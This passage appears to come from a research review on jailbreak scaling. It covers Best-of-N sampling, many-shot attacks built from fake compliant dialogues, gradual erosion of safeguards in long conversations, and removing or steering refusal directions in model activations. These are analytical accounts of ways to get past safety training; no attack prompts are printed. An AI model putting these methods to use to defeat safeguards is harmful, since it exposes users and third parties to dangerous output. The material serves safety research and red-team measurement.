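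Each request's p is also an average, taken over noisy versions of the request. If p is 0.01, one version in 100 might always work while the rest never do, so small changes to the prompt can flip the outcome. Or every version might work 1% of the time, so the noise makes no difference. If a tester samples one response per version, both cases give the same success rate at every N. A smooth aggregate curve is therefore almost no evidence about how sharp the boundary is around any one prompt.

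### Forecasts and a reported crossover

The curve is still useful for forecasting. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries then falls roughly as N^(−b), where b is one of the distribution's two parameters. If 20% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and b is 0.3, about 10% should remain after 1,000.

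The experiments used GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with three attacks and two judges. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumed that each request's observed success rate was its true rate, was off by 12.0 points. The simpler method in effect assumes that if 100 tries at a request all fail, every later try will fail too.

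Other researchers have fitted different curves. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes a saturating exponential for success as a function of the attacker's computing resources. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that the type of curve depends on the attack. They sampled k responses to each prompt and found that the unbroken share fell as a power law when they added nothing to the request. When they added optimised text such as a GCG suffix, it fell faster:

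unbroken share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The last factor is an exponential that eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues attribute it to how the safest prompts behave. If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, they keep up the average rate of failure to get a harmful response, and μ is zero. If the attack gives even the safest prompt some minimum chance of a harmful response, each prompt's chance of not yet having produced one falls at least exponentially with the number of attempts, and μ is positive. The exponential appeared on Llama-3.2-3B, but a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law even under attack.

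### A barrier for each prompt and each variation

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this reading of the crossover. The paper borrows a model from the physics of glasses, in which generation starts in a safe basin and has to cross a barrier to reach an unsafe one. The probability that one response to variation a of prompt b is harmful is

p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T))

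- α is the prompt's baseline barrier. It is the same for all variations of the prompt, and it varies across prompts along a bell curve.
- η is an extra barrier that each variation draws at random. It follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, so small barriers are common and large ones rare. β differs between prompts, and its logarithm also follows a bell curve.
- T is the sampling temperature, which affects only the extra barrier.

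Five numbers describe a whole model under a given kind of noise: the mean and spread of α, the mean and spread of log β, and the correlation between α and log β.

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the fitted means give a typical prompt α = 1.81 and β = 0.407. A variation with no extra barrier has a harm probability of exp(−1.81) = 0.164, the maximum for this prompt. A variation with the average extra barrier, 1/0.407 = 2.46, has a harm probability of exp(−4.27) = 0.014. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effect of that barrier and lowers the probability to 0.0012.

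The harm probability averaged over all variations is e^(−α) × βT/(1 + βT), which is 0.047 for this prompt at temperature 1. If a tester tries 100 variations and samples one response to each, all 100 attempts will fail about 0.8% of the time.

Biroli fitted the model to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For two of them, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, the experiment used 400 harmful prompts, 100 variations of each prompt and 300 responses to each variation. A separate run used 10,000 variations of each prompt, with one response to each variation. The experiment on the other three models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B) was smaller, with 100 prompts, 40 variations of each prompt and 20 or 32 responses to each variation.

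Nearly all of these variations added random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens rather than changing the text. The noise level was tuned for each model so that the typical success rate was between 1% and 5%, so the five numbers describe a model at only one noise level. On Qwen2.5-3B, halving the noise raised the average total barrier from about 3 to 6.8.

The basins and barriers are an assumption. Results at different temperatures give it some support. A fit at temperature 1 predicted success rates at four other temperatures with 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than a version in which temperature also scales the baseline barrier. But any theory that gives the same distribution of success rates would fit the Best-of-N curves equally well.

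### The exponent drifts

In the barrier model, the logarithm of a prompt's success rate roughly follows a bell curve across prompts. This makes extremely resistant prompts too rare to produce a power law, so the share of prompts that remain unbroken should fall increasingly faster than a power law as N grows.

The results of the 10,000-variation runs are consistent with this. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the local exponent (the value of b that fits the curve around a given N) rose from 0.33 at 30 variations to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. A tenfold increase in N roughly halves the unbroken share at an exponent of 0.33 and cuts it to just over an eighth at 0.89. With a second, stricter judge, the exponents were lower but rose in the same way, from 0.13 to 0.65.

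The earlier data contain hints of the same drift. Hughes and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's curve bent slightly away from a power law, and their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

The choice between the two laws matters little for moderate N. When fitted to at most 100 variations, the barrier model and Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution were equally accurate on Qwen2.5-3B up to about 300 variations. Between 100 and 10,000 variations, the barrier model's estimate of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.2 on both Qwen models, while the Beta distribution's was off by a factor of 1.6 on one and 1.9 on the other.

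### The hardest prompt and the crossover

Any finite set of prompts must eventually produce exponential decay, whatever the underlying law. In the invented example, nearly all the requests still unbroken after a million versions are among the ten hardest, so from then on the whole set decays exponentially as they do. Biroli argues that this causes the reported crossover. Each random subset of the 400 prompts followed the predicted curve until its hardest prompt dominated the decay, which happened later in larger subsets.

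The crossover on Qwen2.5-3B came at only about 100 variations, but this may reflect the judge's errors more than the model's behaviour. Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand and found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. For the 20 hardest prompts, only 2 of the 97 responses flagged by the main judge alone were harmful. Those prompts seemed to break because the judge repeatedly flagged harmless responses. With the stricter judge, the barrier model's estimate of the crossover is about 20,000 variations, beyond the range of the test.

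This is good evidence about the crossover in the Qwen data, but it doesn't settle why Halder and colleagues found an exponential with optimised text and none without it. That difference looks like a real effect of the attack. However, a strong attack also makes the hardest prompt in a finite set easier to break, which would move a finite-set crossover to smaller k, within the range they measured. Repeating their attack with many more prompts would distinguish the two explanations, because a crossover caused by the finite set would move to larger k and one caused by a true minimum harm probability would not.

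Neither explanation requires a sharp boundary around any prompt. In both, the crossover depends on how resistant the safest prompts are.

### What the spread across variations adds

A tester has to sample each variation many times to learn about the boundary around one prompt, and the 300 responses per variation make this possible. The table shows how harm probability is distributed over the variations of a typical prompt at temperature 1, calculated from the barrier model's fitted means.

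| Model | Average over variations | Highest possible value | Share of variations below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.049 | 0.069 | under 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.047 | 0.164 | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.077 | 0.625 | 41% |

Gemma and Qwen have nearly the same average, so Best-of-N curves for these two prompts would be almost indistinguishable. Yet Gemma's variations are nearly all alike, while Qwen's differ by a factor of more than 100. Llama comes closest to a cliff, with 41% of variations below 0.001 and 23% above 0.1, but more than a third still lie between those values. (Llama's figures are the least certain of the three, because its fitted means have the widest margins of error.)

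Llama's success rate also rises most abruptly as noise increases. Its median was 0 at a noise level of 0.013 and 18% at 0.017. On Qwen2.5-3B, the median rose from 0.1% to 4.5% as the noise level doubled from 0.024 to 0.048. Even Llama's success rate passes through intermediate values, since the main experiment used a noise level of 0.015, chosen to give a success rate of a few percent.

The direction of the noise matters far more than these averages suggest. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, Biroli shifted existing noise in the direction that a probe trained on the model's activations associated with lower barriers. The shifts changed the noise by less than 2% of its overall size. The smallest raised the harm rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and larger ones raised it to 23.8% and 38.1%. The smallest shift in the opposite direction lowered it to 2.2%, while random shifts of comparable size left it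 at about 6%.

The harm rate around these prompts changes steeply in a few directions and is nearly flat in most others, so random noise will usually miss the steep ones. The harm rate still rose in stages along the steep direction, although these rates are averages over 120 noisy prompts and could hide sharper jumps in some of them. Rates were roughly ten times lower under the stricter judge but followed the same pattern.

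Embedding noise can also move a prompt to points between tokens that no typed text can reach. Biroli repeated the main fit on one model, Qwen2.5-3B, using the kind of text noise that Hughes and colleagues used, and the same equations worked with different parameters. The experiment on directions used only embedding noise, so it is unclear whether a series of small text edits could climb the same slope.

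## How behaviour changes as examples accumulate in the context

Anyone who can send a long prompt can try to raise the probability of harmful output gradually by adding more examples of the behaviour they want. Language models learn from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that reads five film reviews marked "good" or "bad" will usually mark a sixth in the same way.

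Many-shot jailbreaking uses a model's ability to learn from examples in its context to get around its safety training. The attacker writes a fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real question at the end. Each question with its answer is one shot. Since the number of shots can range from one to several hundred, researchers can measure behaviour at many points between refusal and compliance.

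### From 5 shots to 256

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the attack mainly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. On requests for help with things like deception and violence, the rate of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

The researchers also tracked the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer, which can reveal changes long before any harmful answer appears in a sample. Averaged over questions, the negative logarithm of this probability followed a power law:

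−average ln(p) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the model learns from more shots, and K is a floor. If C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, each fourfold increase in shots halves the right-hand side. The probability is 0.0003 at 1 shot, 0.14 at 16, 0.37 at 64 and 0.61 at 256. On this curve, the probability rises gradually between the failure at 5 shots and the success at 256.

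These probabilities do not always describe harm directly, because the formula averages logarithms and can hide large differences between questions. If a model gives the harmful answer to one question with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.0004, averaging the logarithms gives a probability of 0.02, although the average probability is 0.45.

For free-text answers, the formula also tracks the probability of one exact text. On one set of requests, the negative log-probability was around 500, which is a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. A model can be almost certain to write something harmful even when each possible wording is that unlikely. The power law therefore gives the probability of a harmful answer most directly for yes-or-no questions, where that answer is a single word.

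### Safety training moved the starting point

Anil and colleagues fitted the power law repeatedly during safety training. The training raised C, which made harmful answers less likely at any given number of shots, but left α almost unchanged. Training on many-shot attacks of up to ten shots had the same effect. The models started out more likely to refuse, but additional shots reduced refusals about as quickly as before.

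In the example above, doubling C from 8 to 16 raises the number of shots an attacker needs to reach a probability of 0.37 from 64 to 256. Halving α to 0.25 while keeping C at 8 would raise it to 4,096. Only an α of zero, or a high enough floor K, would protect the model at every length. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that this kind of training only delayed the jailbreak.

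Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. In a test with 205 shots, adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, a fall of 4.3 in log-odds. Adding examples of refusals at the start only cut it to 54%.

### A model that weighs evidence

Bigelow and colleagues offer an explanation for why examples change behaviour. They treat the language model as if it were working out which character it should play. Call the target persona c, everything else c′, and the context x. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the odds of c after reading x:

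p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds of the persona are its starting log-odds plus the evidence from the context. Bigelow and colleagues specify these terms as follows.

1. The starting log-odds are a constant, b. It is negative for behaviour that training has suppressed.
2. Every example fits c and contradicts c′. An ideal reasoner would count each one equally, so the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Language models gain less from each new example, so the theory assumes that the nth one adds A × n^(−α), in line with the power laws that Anil and colleagues found. Adding up N of these terms gives approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).
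3. Steering adds a multiple m of a fixed direction to the model's activations. If the model represents the persona as a direction, this shifts the log-odds by a × m, whatever the context.

Together these give

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The persona's answer becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the sum to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

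Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The log-odds are then −6 + √N, and the crossover comes at 36 examples. The probability is 0.12 at 16 examples and 0.88 at 64. Steering that adds 2 raises the starting log-odds to −4 and moves the crossover to 16 examples.

### How a power law can look like a sudden shift

Anil and colleagues describe a smooth power law, while Bigelow and colleagues describe sudden shifts in behaviour. Much of the disagreement arises because they plot different quantities. The table compares the two invented examples.

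| Shots | Power law: −ln(p) | Power law: p | Belief model: log-odds | Belief model: p | Belief model: p with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.0003 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.02 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.14 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.37 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.61 | +10 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

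Anil and colleagues plot the second column on logarithmic axes, where it forms a straight line and no point stands out. Bigelow and colleagues plot probability itself. If the number of shots is on a logarithmic axis, even the power law then starts flat, climbs and levels off.

Still, the two formulas can't both be exact over the whole range. By 256 shots, −ln(p) has fallen to 0.00005 in the belief model but only to 0.5 in the power law. The belief model uses a power law for the evidence that each example adds, and the final probability then follows a steeper curve.

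Even this steeper curve rises gradually as examples are added one at a time. In the unsteered case, no single example raises the probability by more than about 0.02, and it takes 26 more examples to go from 0.25 to 0.75. But doubling the number of examples from 32 to 64 raises the probability from 0.42 to 0.88, which would look like a tipping point to a tester who tried only 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples.

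### Testing the belief model on five personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the model would say a given statement. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the rest, so a model couldn't match the persona by always agreeing.

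The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the logits, which avoids sampling noise and judging errors. They used 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and a range of steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the formula's four numbers (a, b, γ and α) to the resulting 725 averages for each model and persona.

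On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour and 0.97 with the observed crossover points. These correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation with behaviour was also 0.98, though that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

The researchers calculated these correlations on steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, but the fit included every number of examples at other strengths. The test therefore shows that the formula can fill in missing strengths. It is weaker evidence that someone could measure a model at 16 examples and predict its behaviour at 128. A high correlation is also easier to get when many of the values lie on a plateau near 1.

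These averages over 100 sequences could hide abrupt flips in individual sequences, just as averages over many requests could. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than the raw data. Testing for a sharp tipping point would require measuring how probability changes as a single sequence grows, which they don't report.

### The joint map of context and steering

Because examples and steering add to the same sum, Bigelow and colleagues can plot the number of examples on one axis and steering strength on the other. The crossover formula gives a curve that separates the region where the persona dominates from the region where it doesn't. If one unit of steering adds 2 to the sum in the invented example, the curve passes through 64 examples at a strength of −1, 36 at zero, 16 at +1 and 4 at +2.

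Bigelow and colleagues call these regions phases, and warn that behaviour might change suddenly and dramatically when context or steering passes a threshold. But their formula predicts a band of intermediate probabilities along the whole boundary. At 36 examples, raising the probability from 0.25 to 0.75 takes about 1.1 units of steering. The more useful part of the warning is that a model can be close to the boundary without any obvious sign in its outputs. A model with a 0.02 probability of complying refuses nearly every time, but adding 4 to the log-odds, through any mixture of examples and steering, brings it to about even odds.

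The simple sum fails in some cases. Very strong steering pushed the answers back towards 50–50, even in long contexts. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. For personas that the model already tended to adopt, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

The effects of combined attacks don't always add. Anil and colleagues added a GCG suffix to many-shot prompts. The suffix greatly raised the probability of a harmful answer when there were no examples, but had much less effect in longer prompts. If the effects on the log-odds simply added, the suffix would raise them by the same amount at every prompt length. They suspect that the suffix's effect depended on its position in the prompt, which would fit the fragility of optimised suffixes.

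### Do yes-or-no answers stand for harmful text?

Agreeing with a callous statement takes one word and no knowledge, and after that word the model has no further chance to fail. But a harmful free-text answer has to stay on topic for hundreds of tokens and contain something usable.

On Claude 2.0, the tests using harmful personas and free-text requests gave broadly similar trends. About 128 examples were enough for all five models that Anil and colleagues tested to adopt the harmful personas, while harmful responses to the free-text requests were still increasing at the longest prompts. The researchers used a refusal classifier to identify successful jailbreaks, but a response that isn't a refusal may still be useless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks using less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching and 2.7% when a judge assessed the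 content. Many-shot results wouldn't necessarily fall as much if a judge assessed them.

When a judge scores free-text answers, the attack success rate doesn't always follow a single S-curve as the context grows. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful questions, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and GPT-4o as the judge. When the prompt opened with instructions that encouraged misbehaviour, the success rate peaked early, declined as the context grew, and rose again near the maximum length. With harmless instructions, the main change was the rise near the maximum length.

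Their other results are harder to explain if the model is weighing evidence for a persona. Context length mattered more than the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless examples were at least as effective as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler had comparable effects. Harmless answers might count as evidence for a character who answers everything, but filler isn't evidence for any character. Long inputs may weaken the effects of safety training in some way unrelated to what the examples teach.

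Most of those tests used the misleading instructions, though, so they measure how context length affects a model that is already under attack. Content mattered for Claude 2.0, where many examples from one harmful category had no effect on requests from another. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that adding harmless text raised attack success rates on several models, which is evidence that length matters too. It also found that attackers with a lot of computing power gain more from longer contexts than from extra attempts.

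### Many-shot attacks on later models

Attack success rises much less steeply on some later models than on Claude 2.0. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it from 32 to 256 shots in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. The success rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and peaked at 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, at 64 shots. At 256 shots, the attack succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3.

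Qwen's log-odds rise by 0.84 as the number of shots increases eightfold, or about 0.28 per doubling, which is a gentle slope. The exact slope is uncertain because the paper's main results list the same figures, 39.5% for Qwen and 63.5% for Llama, at 32 shots.

In the 32-shot test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave harmful answers about 10% of the time. Attacks that escalated or adapted over several messages succeeded against the same two models 36% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack and the set of requests. A low many-shot success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in longer exchanges.

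Chen and colleagues also tracked the internal states of the two small models while adding examples before a fixed harmful question. They plotted these states on a map fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the state lay among the harmful prompts, which the models refuse. It moved steadily toward the harmless prompts with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and by 16 it lay entirely among them.

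This is some of the best evidence that the effect of examples accumulates gradually, because the intermediate states are visible. But the position on the map doesn't determine what the model does. Qwen's state had fully crossed over by 16 shots, yet at 32 shots the attack still failed about 78% of the time by the lower of the two figures. The map shows only two dimensions of the internal state, and the others may also affect the output.

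The proposed defence adds one example of a refusal, and its effect depends heavily on where the example goes. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, to 42.5% in the middle and to 4.2% at the end. The belief model gives the same total whatever the order of the examples, so it can't explain the difference between the start and the middle. The 4.2% result is harder to interpret because the refusal comes after the harmful question, so the prompt no longer ends with that question.

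The effect of examples also depends on more than their number. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) describes an attack on OpenAI models that needs only about ten examples because it relies on how the prompt frames the task. Adding examples doesn't always improve performance, either. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), which used harmless prediction tasks, going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 4.7% and o3-mini's by 1.8%, and o3-mini got worse after 64. A curve fitted to a few dozen examples may therefore overestimate the effect of several hundred.

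### Long conversations in real products

Many-shot prompts are artificial because the user invents the assistant's past replies, which in a real conversation the model would have written itself. The basic attack needs access to a programming interface, since ordinary chat apps don't let users do this.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI's example was that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

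OpenAI has since said that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

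The second set of tests must have been harder than the first. If safe responses to the self-harm cases rose by half, the rate before that increase can't have been above 67%. OpenAI designed these conversations to be difficult, with the risk becoming clear only over time, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's behaviour over several turns was similar to that of Opus 4.8, and that safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better.

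None of these statements gives a failure rate for each conversation length, so they don't show whether safeguards weaken steadily or fail abruptly at some point. They also don't separate the effect of length from that of content. The chat logs that Johnson and Huo analysed suggest that content matters rather than length, which fits accumulating evidence better than simple fatigue.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) scored every round of 15 conversations in which an attacking model pursued a harmful goal for up to ten rounds. The targets were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four attacks succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second. In the other 11 conversations, every attack in rounds three to ten failed (at least 85 in total), and the models' refusals became firmer.

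Under the belief model, a possible reason is that these conversations filled up with refusals, and each refusal is evidence for a character who refuses, whereas a many-shot prompt fills the context with compliant answers. The sample is too small to establish this, and selection could produce the same pattern. Each conversation ended as soon as an attack succeeded, so the later rounds contain only the combinations of model and goal for which every earlier attack had failed.

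## How refusal changes along a direction inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can steer its activations directly, at any strength, so they can track how refusal changes from one extreme to the other in steps as small as they like. Changes to a prompt are coarser, because an attacker can add examples only one at a time and every edit changes at least one whole token.

This makes continuity a meaningful question, which it isn't for prompts. In a standard transformer, every calculation from the activations to the next-token probabilities is continuous. If the software samples from those probabilities and caps the response length, the probability of a harmful response changes continuously with steering strength. Some models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and their outputs can jump when the choice of subnetworks changes. Even a continuous curve can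 be nearly vertical, so its steepness has to be measured.

### Computing a refusal direction

Between one layer of a transformer and the next, the state of each token is a vector of several thousand numbers. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages of these vectors:

v = (average activation on refused prompts) − (average activation on answered prompts)

Researchers usually read the activations at a single layer, at one of the last tokens before the response begins. To steer the model, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where v is the refusal direction and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards refusal, and a negative α pushes it away. They can also ablate the direction, which means removing the component of h that lies along it. To do this, they scale v to a length of one to get r, then replace h with h − (h·r)r.

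The claim that one such direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that removing the direction made models answer harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

### One direction or several

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance because a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions computed from different samples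 of the same category had similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

Yet adding any of these directions made the model refuse more often across all types of request. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused. Steering Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as human made it cite its own limitations when refusing, while the general safety direction made it cite harm.

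The directions differed in how quickly they took effect. The table shows how often Gemma refused harmless prompts when Joad and colleagues steered it along three of them.

| Category used to compute the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| General safety | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
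| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

At a strength of 60, the refusal rate could be 47% or 100%, depending on the direction. The balance between wanted and unwanted refusals was much more consistent. Wherever a direction made Gemma refuse about 65% of harmless prompts, it also made it refuse 95% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse. So the directions seem to lead through similar behaviour at different speeds. (Comparisons with the unsteered model are less reliable. By design it should refuse half of the harmless prompts, yet the rates at the weakest strength are well below that.)

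The directions probably have a common effect because they share many of the same features. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. For each of 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 features that most distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. Close to 900 features appeared in every list. Some of that overlap may come from the method, because they compared most categories with the same pool of harmless prompts.

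Removing a direction gave less uniform results. Removing any single category's direction turned at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals into non-refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81.1%. Removing the safety direction turned only 1.8%, even though about 65% of the prompts in this pool were about safety or content policy. That result is hard to reconcile with another test, in which Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse.

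*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably, testing one, two, three and five directions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction worked nearly as well as five, both for causing refusals and for removing them. For refusals that followed an instruction to decline every request, even five directions didn't give reliable control.

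Part of that contrast may come from how Wang and colleagues built the directions. They computed the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts, but the general ones from refusing and helpful responses to the same harmless prompt. Still, the safety directions did not fully remove the instructed refusals, which supports the view that these refusals work differently. A single direction therefore remains a reasonable first approximation for the boundary between harmful and benign outputs.

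### Refusal rate against steering strength

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, measured refusal in Llama-3.1-8B at many steering strengths. They computed a direction from examples pooled across seven datasets and scaled it to a length of one. They added it to make the model refuse harmless requests and subtracted it to make the model answer harmful ones. Each column in the table covers 100 prompts, and another language model judged the responses.

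| Steering strength | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless but risky-looking requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Degenerate responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 32% | 2% | not given |
| 2 | 0% | 75% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 15% | 93% | 19% | 0% |
| 6 | 79% | 99% | 47% | 10% |
| 8 | 92% | 100% | 81% | 13% |
| 10 | not tested | not tested | 88% | 45% |
| 12 | not tested | not tested | 75% | 93% |

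The strengths are labels from an earlier scale, and the vectors that Bodin and colleagues added were 1.14 times as long as the labels indicate. On the table's scale, the average refusal example and the average compliance example in their data are about 3.15 units apart.

For ordinary requests, the refusal rate follows a steep S-curve as steering strength increases. Most of the change happens between strengths 4 and 6, where the refusal rate rises by 64 percentage points and the log-odds by about 3.1. If the log-odds had kept rising at that pace, the refusal rate would have reached nearly 99% at a strength of 8. It reached only 92%, so the top of the curve is flatter than the straight-line rule in Bigelow and colleagues' account of steering predicts.

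A control experiment suggests that the direction matters more than the size of the push. When Bodin and colleagues added a random vector of the same length, Llama refused at most 1% of the ordinary requests at any strength. The data used to compute the direction also mattered. At a strength of 6, the model refused 30% of ordinary requests with a direction computed from the Do-Not-Answer dataset, compared with 79% with the pooled direction. A poorly estimated direction can make the boundary look more gradual than it is, because part of the added vector doesn't affect refusal.

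Bodin and colleagues used greedy decoding, so their smooth curve mostly reflects differences in where the 100 prompts flip between refusal and compliance. Like other averages over many requests, it doesn't show that refusal changes gradually for any single request.

### When stronger steering stops working

In the column for harmful requests, the share answered initially follows an S-curve. Between strengths 2 and 8, the log-odds of an answer rise fairly steadily, by 1.3 to 1.7 for every two units. The share peaks at 88% and then falls to 75%, by which point almost all responses are degenerate, meaning that they repeat themselves or end in a loop.

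Even the peak overstates the number of usable answers, because the judge assessed compliance separately from repetition and could count a response as both compliant and degenerate. At a strength of 12, at least 68 of the 75 answers must have been degenerate.

The decline is steeper on Tülu-3-8B, an open model built on the same base as Llama-3.1-8B. Tülu answered 38% of a different set of harmful requests at a strength of 4, 79% at 6, 91% at 8 and 26% at 12. The useful range can also be very narrow for a single prompt. In one published example, Tülu first complied at a strength of 7.5 and was repeating itself at 8.

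Steering more strongly towards refusal can also make a model refuse less. When Joad and colleagues steered a Llama model with a direction built from sparse-autoencoder features for incomplete requests, the refusal rate fell from 97% to 77% as the strength rose from 1.0 to 1.2. They write that refusal rises steadily with strength, which fits their Gemma results but not these. They don't explain the fall, though a breakdown in the model's output is a likely cause.

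As the strength increases, the model eventually stops producing coherent text, so over a wide enough range these curves are neither steps nor S-curves. A tester who tries only one very high strength may therefore miss a boundary that a moderate strength would cross.

### What a threshold strength can show

Some researchers report only the steering strength at which refusal has changed by a set amount. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with individual features from sparse autoencoders at eight strengths, from 0.25 to 20. They defined a feature's threshold as the smallest tested strength that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

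In one test on Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached the threshold, 87 of them at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. These results don't show how suddenly refusal changed, because a feature that raises refusal from 10% to 100% at a strength of 3 is counted the same as one that raises it from 10% to 20%. The exact strength is also uncertain, since no strengths between 3 and 5 were tested and a feature recorded at 5 could have reached the threshold anywhere above 3.

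In a second test on Gemma-2-2B, which used a larger dictionary of features, 3% of features never raised refusal by 5 points and 30% never raised it by 20. So about 27% had a small but measurable effect, of at least 5 points but less than 20. Other features raised refusal on the same prompts by 20 points or more, so there was room for a larger increase, and the features with small effects can't have produced a cliff within the tested range.

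This evidence against steps is only moderately strong. Rewording the prompts moved refusal rates by 3 or 4 points in pilot runs, so some of the 5-point effects may be noise. The refusal detector, which searched for stock phrases, also found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified.

Khan and colleagues mainly wanted to predict the thresholds. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less steering, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55 on Gemma-2-9B. Steering along one feature also steers partly along similar ones, and the neighbours of the features that needed the least steering pointed about 3.4 times as strongly towards refusal. Thresholds therefore depend on which other features lie near a direction, as well as on how close the prompts are to the boundary.

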